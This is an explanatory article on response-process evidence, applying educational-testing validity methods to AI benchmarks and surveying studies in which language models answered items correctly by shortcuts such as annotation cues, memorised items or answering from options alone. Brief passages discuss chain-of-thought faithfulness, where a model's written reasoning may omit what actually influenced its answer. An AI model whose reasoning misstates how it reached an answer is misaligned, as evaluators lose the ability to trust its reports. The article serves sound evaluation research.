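# Response-process evidence: do AI models solve benchmark items the intended way?

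## What is response-process evidence, and what can a score not show?

Response-process evidence is evidence about how a test taker gets from a question to an answer. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where researchers time people or ask them to think aloud as they work. Developers of artificial intelligence report what their models can do largely through benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Response-process evidence matters here because a benchmark score is usually a count of right answers.

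A teacher asks two students to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One notices that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and that there are fifty such pairs, which gives 5,050. The other has seen this famous problem before and writes down 5,050 from memory. Both get full marks. If the teacher wanted to find out who can spot structure in a sum, the mark is good evidence about the first student but almost no evidence about the second. Asking for the sum from 1 to 137 would show the difference, because the first student could still pair the numbers, with one left over in the middle, and get 9,453, while the second could no longer rely on memory.

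An item is one question or task together with its reference answer or scoring rule, such as the teacher's question here. The construct is the skill or knowledge that testers want a score to measure, which here is the ability to spot structure in a sum. A response process is the operations that take a person or a model from the item to an answer. An accepted strategy is a method that experts agree exercises the targeted skill, and it can differ from the method in the answer key. For example, a student who sees that the hundred numbers average 50.5 and multiplies by 100 has used the skill the teacher wanted to test. An unintended route is any way of reaching a credited answer without the targeted skill, such as remembering 5,050.

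Whether a strategy is acceptable depends on the construct being measured, and can't be settled from the item alone. Suppose a student applies the formula n(n + 1)/2, which she learned by rote. That is fine if the construct is "can add up an arithmetic series", but most teachers would object if it is "can find structure in an unfamiliar problem".

### Five sources of validity evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, 2014), the field's main reference work, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. On this view, a test can be valid only for a stated interpretation of its scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. If a system solves International Mathematical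 Olympiad problems accurately, someone could conclude that it will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached expert human mathematical reasoning. The second conclusion goes much further beyond what was tested, so it needs considerably more evidence.

The *Standards* list five sources of such evidence. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) gives worked examples for several, some from a reading and mathematics test for adults in Massachusetts.

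- Test content: experts compare the items with what the test should cover. Reading teachers rated how well each Massachusetts reading item measured its objective, and judged 73% of the items adequate.
- Response processes: researchers check whether test takers, in answering, do what the interpretation assumes they do.
- Internal structure: statisticians look at how answers to different items hang together. One test of "computational thinking", supposedly made up of several dimensions, turned out to measure a single one.
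- Relations to other variables: scores should correlate with scores on similar tests, and less with scores on different ones. Massachusetts reading and mathematics scores correlated at .73 and .67 with the same subjects on a high-school equivalency test, and at .45 to .50 across subjects.
- Consequences of testing: researchers ask what follows when people use the scores, for example whether schools neglect the subjects that nobody tests.

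Most of this evidence would fail to identify the student with the good memory. Experts who read the item would approve of it. If the whole test consisted of famous problems, her answers would be consistent with one another, and her score would correlate with her score on any other test of famous problems. The consequences would reveal the problem only later, when she struggled in a class that was too hard for her. A well-chosen outside variable, such as a test of freshly written problems, could reveal it sooner, but it would not show how she had been getting her answers. Response-process evidence addresses that question directly.

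Response-process evidence is not always required. The *Standards* call for it when the interpretation of a score rests on a premise about how people answer. They also allow that a construct may concern only whether someone solved the problem, by whatever route. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, adapts the concept to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In Lin's version, the evidence has to show that the mechanisms behind the outputs match the processes that the interpretation presupposes. A developer who claims only that a model gets school arithmetic right on items like these therefore needs less of this evidence than one who claims that the model reasons.

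### Irrelevant variance, and what an item calls on

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, supplied much of the vocabulary for threats to test validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he describes two threats. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and misses part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ between test takers for reasons unrelated to the construct. This variance can lower scores, as when heavy reading demands reduce a poor reader's score on a test of subject knowledge. It can also raise them, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness." His examples are stray clues in an item's format, a comprehension passage that some readers already know well, and a sight-reading test in which the musician has already practiced the piece. The closest AI equivalent to the practiced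 piece is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data.

Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. He also asks testers to show that respondents actually use the processes that experts think a task involves.

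That demand rests on a distinction the psychologist Susan Embretson drew in 1983. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge an item calls on, while nomothetic span concerns how test scores relate to other measures. To study construct representation, researchers break a task into component processes, write items that vary those demands, and check whether difficulty changes as their model predicts. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* describes this approach (and cites Embretson as Whitely). To study nomothetic span, researchers compute correlations between test scores and other measures. *The mistuning perception test* describes a test of whether listeners can hear out-of-tune singing or playing, and compares its scores with 11 other measures of musical ability, six from questionnaires and five from listening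 tests.

A test can have strong evidence of span even when its makers know little about what people do when they take it. AI benchmarks are prone to this. Many models are tested on the same benchmarks, so correlations are easy to compute, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks. This is evidence of span, but it provides almost no evidence about construct representation. Findings about people cannot fill that gap, because an item that forces a person to hold five numbers in mind may not require a machine to do the same.

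### Two models with the same score

Suppose a researcher could observe how two models reached each of their answers to the same 100 items. The figures here are invented.

| | Model A, right | Model A, wrong | Model B, right | Model B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By an accepted strategy | 63 | 12 | 35 | 5 |
| Without the targeted skill | 7 | 18 | 35 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Both models score 70%. Model A got 90% of its right answers by an accepted strategy, and model B got 50%. If someone rewrote the items so that the unintended routes stopped working, and nothing else changed, model A would drop to 63% and model B to 35%. Nobody could have predicted these drops from the score, because 70% is compatible with any number from 0 to 70 in the top left cell.

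Model A also used the targeted skill on 12 items that were marked wrong. It may have made an arithmetic error in the last line or given a correct answer in a format that the scoring program rejects, or the answer key may be wrong. Counting such cases, model A used the skill on 75 items and model B on 40, so their shared score of 70 slightly understates A's use of the skill and greatly overstates B's. Yang and Embretson make a related point about diagnostic tests for people, which is that the pattern of items someone solves matters as well as the number.

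Some answers don't fit neatly into one cell. A model may recall a similar problem and then adapt the solution, and researchers who classify such answers differently will fill in different numbers. They also need records of each answer before they can classify any. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of such records, together with a habit of reporting only results for whole benchmarks, worsens the validity problems of AI evaluation.

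### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers train on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. The network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass. A model that replies "5050" straight after the question has used only a few forward passes, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell whether those passes did something like pairing, something like recall, or something else that has no standard name in mathematics.

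Lin considers validity threatened when outputs come from next-token prediction and not from the psychological process that the score interpretation assumes. This is a serious objection for a questionnaire item such as "I feel anxious in social situations". It is much weaker for the sum from 1 to 100, because a language model gives every answer by next-token prediction, whether the network computed it or retrieved it. Lin also notes that a model may favour a multiple-choice option because of its position in the list, which is a more relevant concern for benchmarks.

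A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its final answer. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next forward pass, so it can write down an intermediate result, such as 68 × 138 = 9,384, and use it later. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained further to write long chains of thought, commonly by rewarding correct final answers. Like a benchmark score, such a reward does not distinguish an accepted strategy from an unintended route to the right answer.

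A reasoning trace is the stored record of a model's chain of thought. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, the trace also includes its actions. Traces are the obvious place to look for response processes, provided the text reflects what produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

Studies may involve thousands of traces, too many for a few people to read, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that labels or grades another model's output. The judge also needs checking, as the *Standards* call for with human scorers, who should apply the intended criteria and ignore, for instance, handwriting. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) applies the same principle to a judge model that rates other models on nine cognitive dimensions and returns six component judgments, excerpts as evidence and a confidence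 score for each.

### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to check a judge model's labels is to have a person label some of the same traces and compare. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose a person reads 100 traces and labels 80 "accepted strategy" and 20 "unintended route". A judge model that labels everything "accepted strategy" will agree with the person 80% of the time, even though it misses all 20 unintended routes.

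Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would give, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A better judge might also label 80 traces "accepted" and 20 "unintended", and match the person on 70 of the accepted and 10 of the unintended. Observed agreement is again 0.80. Two raters labeling at random in those proportions would both choose "accepted" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both choose "unintended" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the useless judge, p_e is 0.80 and kappa is zero. When both raters split their labels evenly, chance agreement is only 0.50, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. Interpreting kappa therefore requires knowing how common each label is, especially where unintended routes are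 rare.

### How often benchmarks come with such evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of the field. From 46,114 papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, it selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers against a common list of questions. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

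These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was .524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which assumes that each available option is equally likely to be chosen by chance. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time.

Bean and colleagues write that for many constructs, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct. But their review had no question about response processes, so it gives no count of benchmarks that offer such evidence. Their data on scoring suggest that the number is small. Exact matching, which compares an answer with the reference and ignores how the model got there, was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only metric in 40.7%. Validity frameworks for AI can also omit response processes, which have no entry in Salaudeen and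 colleagues' table of validity types.

Response-process evidence is also rare in tests of people. According to Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, the *Standards* first treated response processes as an explicit source of evidence in 1999. One later review found such evidence in 1.8% of the validity papers it covered, and another found it in 14% of validation studies in medical outcomes research. Padilla and Benítez searched the literature since 1999 themselves and kept 63 papers, most of them about health questionnaires. The evidence may be rare partly because the term is vague. Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that assessment researchers have no consensus on what response-process data are.

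## How do testers of people find out how an answer was reached?

The most direct method is to have people talk while they work. A researcher gives someone an item, asks them to say whatever goes through their mind, and records what they say. Psychologists call this record a verbal protocol, and for much of the twentieth century they did not think highly of the method. Karl Lashley wrote in 1923 that introspection might serve as a preliminary survey, but that objective measurement had to follow.

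Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, found it odd that psychologists who objected to what people said while working toward an answer still accepted the spoken answer itself as hard data, whether it was "yes" or the solution to a problem. They proposed treating both as data that a theory has to explain. Psychologists who record speech need at least a rough theory of how people produce it, just as physicists who weigh things need a rough theory of the balance.

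### What people can report

In their theory, a person attends to a small amount of information at any moment, perhaps four familiar items, which is held in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud can report what is there. Some of it also reaches long-term memory, and the person may be able to retrieve it later. People cannot report information they never attended to, so if a researcher asks about it, they have to guess.

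When someone multiplies 17 by 45 in their head, Ericsson and Simon expect short-term memory to hold the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the final 765 at different moments. A person thinking aloud could mention any of them. If the same person adds 3 and 4, the 7 comes straight from long-term memory, with no intermediate steps to mention. Practice can make other tasks similar, because a well-practiced process typically runs about ten times faster and its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory. The student who knows 5,050 by heart would therefore have little to say, but so would a student who has paired numbers so often that she does it at a glance.

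Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization, according to how much work the speaker does before speaking.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices thoughts that are already in words | Saying "carry the three" while multiplying | None |
| 2 | Puts nonverbal thoughts into words | Describing shapes while comparing pictures | Slower, otherwise the same |
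| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move | The process itself may change |

The experiments they review mostly fit this account. Karpf had 40 people think aloud while they worked out which feature told pairs of letters apart, and another 20 work in silence. The two groups solved about equally many problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith went further and had people state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about shifting disks between pegs. Those people needed fewer moves and did much better on a harder version afterwards. This is useful for teaching, but it doesn't show how people solve the puzzle when nobody asks them for reasons.

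Explanations given after the task are weaker evidence, partly because people forget. A shift of attention can wipe short-term memory within seconds, so a delayed report depends on whatever reached long-term memory. Reports are more reliable when someone describes a short task immediately after finishing it. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), an experiment on decision making, found that people who talked during the task made more remarks than those who reported afterward, and that their remarks gave more insight into the steps.

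The researcher's questions can also make people's reports less reliable. A person asked "How did you do these?" after thirty items can answer from general knowledge of how such items should be done, without recalling any of them. "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is worse, because anyone can say yes. If a person mentions unprompted, halfway through, that they are trying to get X first, that is better evidence, because the remark is hard to explain unless it is true.

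### Think-aloud interviews and cognitive labs

*Module 12*, a training course for test researchers by Leighton and Lehman, distinguishes two kinds of interview that testers use. Think-aloud interviews trace how people solve problems, and cognitive labs examine how people understand what they read. The interviewer should mostly keep quiet in a think-aloud interview, but in a cognitive lab it makes sense to ask what someone took a word or a question to mean.

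The second job matters because students who misread a question are solving a different one. *Tales of the expected*, from Cambridge Assessment, warns that examiners may never find out whether those students could have answered the intended question. Horizon Research's *Cognitive Interviews* describes how one team dealt with this problem while writing a science test for middle school teachers. The team typically held three or more interviews per item to check that teachers read it as intended and needed science knowledge to get it right. They rewrote items that failed and held new interviews after substantial changes.

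Testers don't name these methods consistently. For example, the College Board, which owns the SAT college admissions test, calls its think-aloud study a set of "cognitive interviews".

### A study from start to finish

That study, *The Cognitively Complex Thinking Required by Select Digital SAT Suite Questions* (Patterson, Carling and colleagues, 2024), shows what the work involves. American states that use the SAT to hold schools accountable have to give the federal government evidence that the test makes students think in complex ways. The researchers chose 20 reading and writing questions and 20 mathematics questions, and wrote down in advance what a student would do if each question worked as intended. Without such a list, a sympathetic reader could find complex thinking in almost any transcript.

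Twenty-six high school students took the reading and writing questions and 23 took the mathematics, each alone with an interviewer on Zoom. The interviewer first demonstrated thinking aloud, and the student practiced. The interviewer was then supposed to speak only if the student fell silent for a while or was clearly working without talking. A reminder to keep talking is neutral because it doesn't push the student into explaining an answer, as "Why did you pick that one?" would have.

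Subject experts then read the transcripts and marked whether each student had shown each behavior on the list. For every question they calculated a "differential":

D = C − A,

where C is the number of students who answered correctly, and A the number who answered correctly and also showed the intended behavior. If 20 students get a question right and 17 of them show the behavior, D is 3. D estimates how many right answers came without the targeted skill, though a student may have used the skill without mentioning it.

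All the reading and writing questions had differentials of 5 or less, the limit the researchers had set for a question that performs as intended. Of the 20 mathematics questions, 17 were within the limit and two exceeded it. The remaining question had a nominally perfect differential of zero, but nobody solved it, and the researchers sensibly treated it as an outlier.

The limit was generous for such a small group. If ten students solved a question, but only five of them in the intended way, the question would pass. The standard also differed by subject. A reading answer had to show every behavior on the list, while a mathematics answer needed only one. When two questions failed, the researchers concluded from the transcripts that students had still reasoned in complex ways. They may well be right, but it means their conclusion did not depend on the limit.

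Coding also requires judgment, so researchers have a second person independently code some of the same transcripts and measure how well the two agree. For simple labels, they can use Cohen's kappa. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, by Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), coders drew each person's search for a solution as a graph of steps, so the researchers counted how many changes would turn one coder's graph into the other's. Two of the researchers coded the same 50 recordings, and each spent over eight hours on average. At that pace, the full set of 4,947 would have taken 816 hours, so they used a language model to code it instead.

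### When the evidence changed what a test seemed to measure

Noble, Suarez and colleagues (2012), in *I never thought of it as freezing*, interviewed 36 fifth-grade students about six multiple-choice items from the Massachusetts science test. On five of the six, students often said they had used different knowledge from what the item targeted. Students from low-income households and students still learning English were also more likely than middle-class native speakers to answer wrongly despite showing in the interview that they knew the science. If that holds more widely, part of the score gap between these groups is construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense, though a study of 36 students and six items can't establish how large a part.

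Interviews can also help testers interpret a score in more detail. Hamilton, Nussbaum and Snow (1997) interviewed and observed 41 high school students as they answered written science questions, and 49 younger students as they did hands-on tasks. The interviews supported splitting science achievement into subscales, including one for spatial and mechanical ability. In *Exploring Differential Item Functioning on Science Achievement Tests*, Hamilton and Snow (1998) then looked for items that were easier for one sex than for the other among otherwise comparable students. The items that favored boys mostly involved visualization and drew on experience from outside school, which is a reason to doubt that the total score measures only what students learned in science class.

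Students can answer some reading-test questions without reading the passage. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students only the questions. The students still scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. The researchers concluded that the task substantially measured something other than reading comprehension. After the College Board revised the test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* found the same weakness and classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

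These experiments show that an unintended route exists, but not what it is. To find out, Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave students the questions without the passages, then surveyed them about their strategies. The students most often reported looking for answers consistent with the other questions, or working out the missing passage's theme from the whole set. These strategies also worked better than the others. This makes the above-chance scores seem less worrying, because piecing together a theme from fragments is closer to reading than noticing that the longest option tends to be right, though it is still not what most people mean by understanding a passage.

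Ericsson and Simon put the least trust in reports like questionnaires filled in afterwards. Students without a passage also have to improvise, so their strategies may differ from those they use when they have it. But Liao's *Exploring Task-completion Processes in L2 Reading Assessments* cites studies in which students regarded multiple-choice reading tasks as problem-solving or test-taking, which suggests that they may approach the questions this way even with the passage.

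### Response times and eye movements

Testers could use an eye tracker to record where a student looks and for how long, without having to ask the student anything. A student who answers before looking at the passage did not use it. But looking at the passage doesn't prove that the student used it, since they can run their eyes over every line and still answer from the options.

Response times are easier to collect, because a computer can log them for every test taker. If a question takes ten seconds to read and someone answers it correctly after three, they probably guessed or recognized it. Times also help with the student who says only "5,050". An instant answer is consistent with memory or long practice. A delay of half a minute suggests that she worked something out without saying so, but she may just as well have been distracted.

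Ericsson and Simon treat response times, eye fixations and spoken remarks equally, as traces of the process that produced an answer. Each needs a theory to connect it with that process. An interpretation is safer when traces with different weaknesses support it.

### Does talking change the process?

If thinking aloud changes how people solve a problem, even an accurate record of what they say won't show how they would have solved it silently. Wurgaft and colleagues tested for such changes with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to play without instructions to talk. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% of trials and the control group 53%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group was reliably slower, taking 125.1 seconds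 against 117.7.

Thinking aloud could make some problems easier and others harder while barely changing the average, which would suggest that people had switched methods. The researchers therefore compared how difficult each problem was for the two groups. Problem difficulty in the think-aloud group correlated at 0.79 with difficulty in the control group, only slightly lower than the 0.83 correlation between two halves of the think-aloud group. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behavior.

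This mostly answers the objection for a task like this one, though with only 60 controls it remains quite possible that thinking aloud lowers performance by a few percentage points. Silence may be the bigger practical problem. In 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials, people said nothing relevant to the task, even though the software reminded them to speak.

The remaining protocols helped explain why people failed the problems that need division. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 only as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). People solved 20% of the division problems and 59% of the others. Scores alone would have shown that the division problems were harder, but not that 47% of the people who failed them had never tried dividing.

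Thinking aloud works less well on some other tasks. Patterson and colleagues mention an experiment by Kirk and Ashcraft, who found signs that talking changed how adults do simple arithmetic and doubted that the reports were accurate. Ericsson and Simon's theory offers an explanation, since adults retrieve most simple sums automatically and have little to report. But Russo, Johnson and Stephens, whom Patterson and colleagues also cite, could not tell from theory in advance which tasks would be affected, and they recommend a silent control group, which the SAT study did not have.

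### Do people know why they answered as they did?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made a more radical objection. They reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced a response, and sometimes unaware that their response has changed. When people are asked for a cause, they offer a plausible theory of what would cause such a response. In several of the experiments, participants identified the real influences no better than outside observers did. Even a correct report may therefore be correct only because the person's theory happened to fit.

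One of the disputed cases is an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once, and the solution was to turn one of them into a pendulum. Maier gave a hint during the task, and some people who then found the solution did not mention the hint when he later asked about the solution.

Ericsson and Simon reply that the failures come from asking people, often long after the event, for information they never attended to. They point out that in Maier's results, the people who failed to mention the hint were those who had reached the solution in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step also reported the hint.

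The reply supports using think-aloud reports to learn the steps of a solution, such as whether a student set up an equation. It gives much less support for using them to learn what caused an answer, and even by its account, an influence can change someone's answer without leaving anything to report. A tester who suspects that students favor the first option in a list should therefore reorder the options and see whether the answers change.

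### What carries over to a model's written reasoning

The procedures also work well for AI models. Researchers can write down the accepted strategies before they read a model's chain of thought, avoid leading questions, and have two people code the same traces. They can also remove the passage from a reading item and see how the model scores, which doesn't require trusting anything it writes. Specific detail is still better evidence than a general description, so an intermediate result that the final answer depends on is stronger evidence than "I will solve this step by step".

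A model's chain of thought comes before its answer, like a verbal report recorded during a task, while an explanation that a user requests later resembles a retrospective report. Response times are harder to apply to models. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token however hard the item is, so the number of tokens it writes is the closer equivalent to a person's response time.

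The assumption about short-term memory is the most doubtful one for AI models. People can voice much of a long calculation because it has to pass through short-term memory, which is small and whose contents they can put into words. A model's forward pass works on thousands of numbers at once, and the model can use an intermediate result without writing it down. A calculation with more successive steps than one pass can perform has to go through the text at some point, but the words need not carry their ordinary meaning.

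A model builds on what it has written, so the writing is part of how it reaches an answer. A model that must answer at once is therefore doing a different task. Comparing the two conditions measures how much the writing helps, which is not the purpose of a silent control group.

Finally, Ericsson and Simon rely on instructions that discourage people from explaining themselves. Language models learn from text that people mostly wrote for readers, full of explanations and plausible causes, and that training doesn't favor a raw record of thinking over a presentable argument. A chain of thought may therefore resemble Level 3 verbalization even though the model writes it before the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's objection applies at least as strongly to models as to people, and researchers test it much as Maier did, by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it.

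## By what unintended routes have models answered questions correctly?

Researchers can look for unintended routes by hiding part of an item, or changing it as the teacher did with the sum from 1 to 137, and seeing what happens to the score. Tests of this kind on question-and-answer benchmarks cover four main routes.

| Route | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in the wording | Hide part of the item, or write items where the cue points to a wrong answer | The cue gives answers away, or models go wrong where it misleads |
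| Answering from the options | Hide the question and show only the options | The options contain enough to beat chance |
| Memorized items | Show the start of an item and have the model continue it | The model has probably seen the item before |
| Familiar wording | Change text that shouldn't affect the answer | The score depends on that text |

All four tests are indirect because researchers have to give the model something other than the original item, so the results can't establish how a model answered any particular item in its original form. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to detect guessing on hard science questions, or agents that find the answer somewhere rather than working it out.

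### Cues in the items

The classic case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers paid online workers to read a premise and write one hypothesis of each kind. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the hypotheses were that at least three people were on the dock (entailment), that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she was not taking money for them (contradiction).

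Anyone who reads enough of these hypotheses can start to guess the label without the premise. Workers often contradicted a premise by adding a "no" or "nobody", wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, and wrote entailed ones by making the premise vaguer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained a simple classifier on only the words and pairs of neighboring words in the hypotheses, without the premises. It labeled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%.

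That shows the cues exist, but not that better models use them. The researchers therefore split the test items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests the model relied on the cues, but the first group may also be easier for legitimate reasons. For example, "animal" is a cue for entailment because workers often replaced "dog" with it, and a dog is an animal.

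Comparing a model that sees the full item with one that sees only half can also mislead. On the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a harder dataset, a model that saw the premise and the hypothesis scored 43.3% and 43.0%, and one that saw only the hypothesis scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The paper attributes these small gaps to items so difficult that seeing the premise hardly helped, although the gaps look like a sign that the first model ignored the premise.

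Researchers can also remove the cue instead of hiding part of an item. Niven and Kao did this for a test of argument comprehension in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). BERT, a leading language model at the time, had scored within three points of untrained people. With the main cues removed, its best score was essentially random, and they concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". The strongest single cue was the word "not", though BERT had relied on it less than simpler models had and used subtler combinations of words.

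A more pointed test uses items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and only 261 contradict it. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the rule gives the right label if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if it is "The actor was paid by the judge". To test this rule and two narrower versions of it, they generated HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs, and made the rule fail on half of them.

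BERT and three other models, all trained on MultiNLI, were nearly always right on items where the rule works. Where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. If the new items had merely been confusing, the scores should have been closer to 50%. Scores near zero mean that the models consistently gave the wrong answer the rule predicts. BERT did not always follow the rule, though, and got 39% right on one type of sentence with "and".

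A score can also fall because altered items are harder or more ambiguous than the originals. McCoy and colleagues merged the "neutral" and "contradiction" labels because the difference was often unclear in their sentences, and they tested people on some of the HANS items. Online workers scored 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so the HANS items are harder. But the workers did about equally well whether the right label was entailment (75%) or not (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. Added difficulty therefore can't explain why the models were nearly perfect on the entailment items and nearly always wrong on the rest.

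These models had learned the task from hundreds of thousands of examples that shared the test items' quirks. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data made most of them do very well on HANS. Today's models learn from far broader text, so the old results are weak evidence of how these newer models read sentences.

Benchmarks still contain cues to the correct answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) includes a check that uses no model and picks the shorter of two candidate answers. This rule scored 88.8% on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones. On HaluEval, the correct answer was shorter by 11.6 tokens on average. People wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the false ones, so style also distinguishes them. On the 12 other benchmarks the paper checked, picking the shortest answer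 scored below chance. The check shows that a high score on TriviaQA and HaluEval is possible without any knowledge of the subject, but not whether any language model uses answer length this way.

### Answering without the question

Language models can often answer multiple-choice items without seeing the question, much as college students in the SAT experiments could answer reading questions without the passage. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, on a benchmark where people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones.

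Researchers tested three explanations for how models could answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. To test for memorization, they showed each question with four identical copies of the right answer, or with blank options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. The researchers then tested whether some options look right on their own. On two of the benchmarks, models that judged each option separately did worse than models that saw all four together, so the latter were probably comparing options. Finally, models had to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 cases where one model guessed a question that the options could answer and reached the right answer through it, 42% of its guesses matched the original question in meaning.

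Newer models are better at answering from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions that a Ukrainian state commission had published for its appellate judge exam. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the options, eight times per item in shuffled order. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items; guessing would be expected to produce that result on less than one item. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, also without seeing the questions.

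Part of an options-only score can come from a habit of choosing one position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered items because it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right on 29% of them. To rule this out, Ovcharov took 400 of the items and moved the right option through all four positions. Suppose that a model chooses position j with probability q_j whatever the options say. Its accuracy is then q_j when the right option is in position j, and

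q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D = 1,

so the four accuracies must add up to 1. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 2.009, about twice what any positional habit could produce. Ovcharov scored 18 models on the full filtered set and subtracted what each one's habit would earn. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept an advantage of between 8 and 27 percentage points, and none of the others kept more than about 3.

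With the questions visible, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the filtered items. It may well use the question whenever it has one, so it doesn't follow that about half of its right answers come from the options. It's also debatable whether answering from the options counts as an unintended route here. One item is about what a child under 14 may do independently. Its options include "minor everyday transactions", the phrase in the Civil Code, and "various everyday transactions", which is not legal language. Someone who knows the code could spot the right phrase without the question. That is close to an accepted strategy if the exam is meant to measure knowledge of the statutes, but not if it is meant to measure whether someone can apply the law to a question.

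In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. All 12 did well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then read 180 reasoning traces that three models wrote for ARC items. Some models used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. When a model inferred a question and answered correctly, the inferred question matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly.

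This makes it hard to treat every correct answer given without seeing the question as cheating. Reconstructing a question takes knowledge, though it is a different skill from answering a question the model can see. The evidence also depends on what models write about their own reasoning, which the researchers consider weak evidence.

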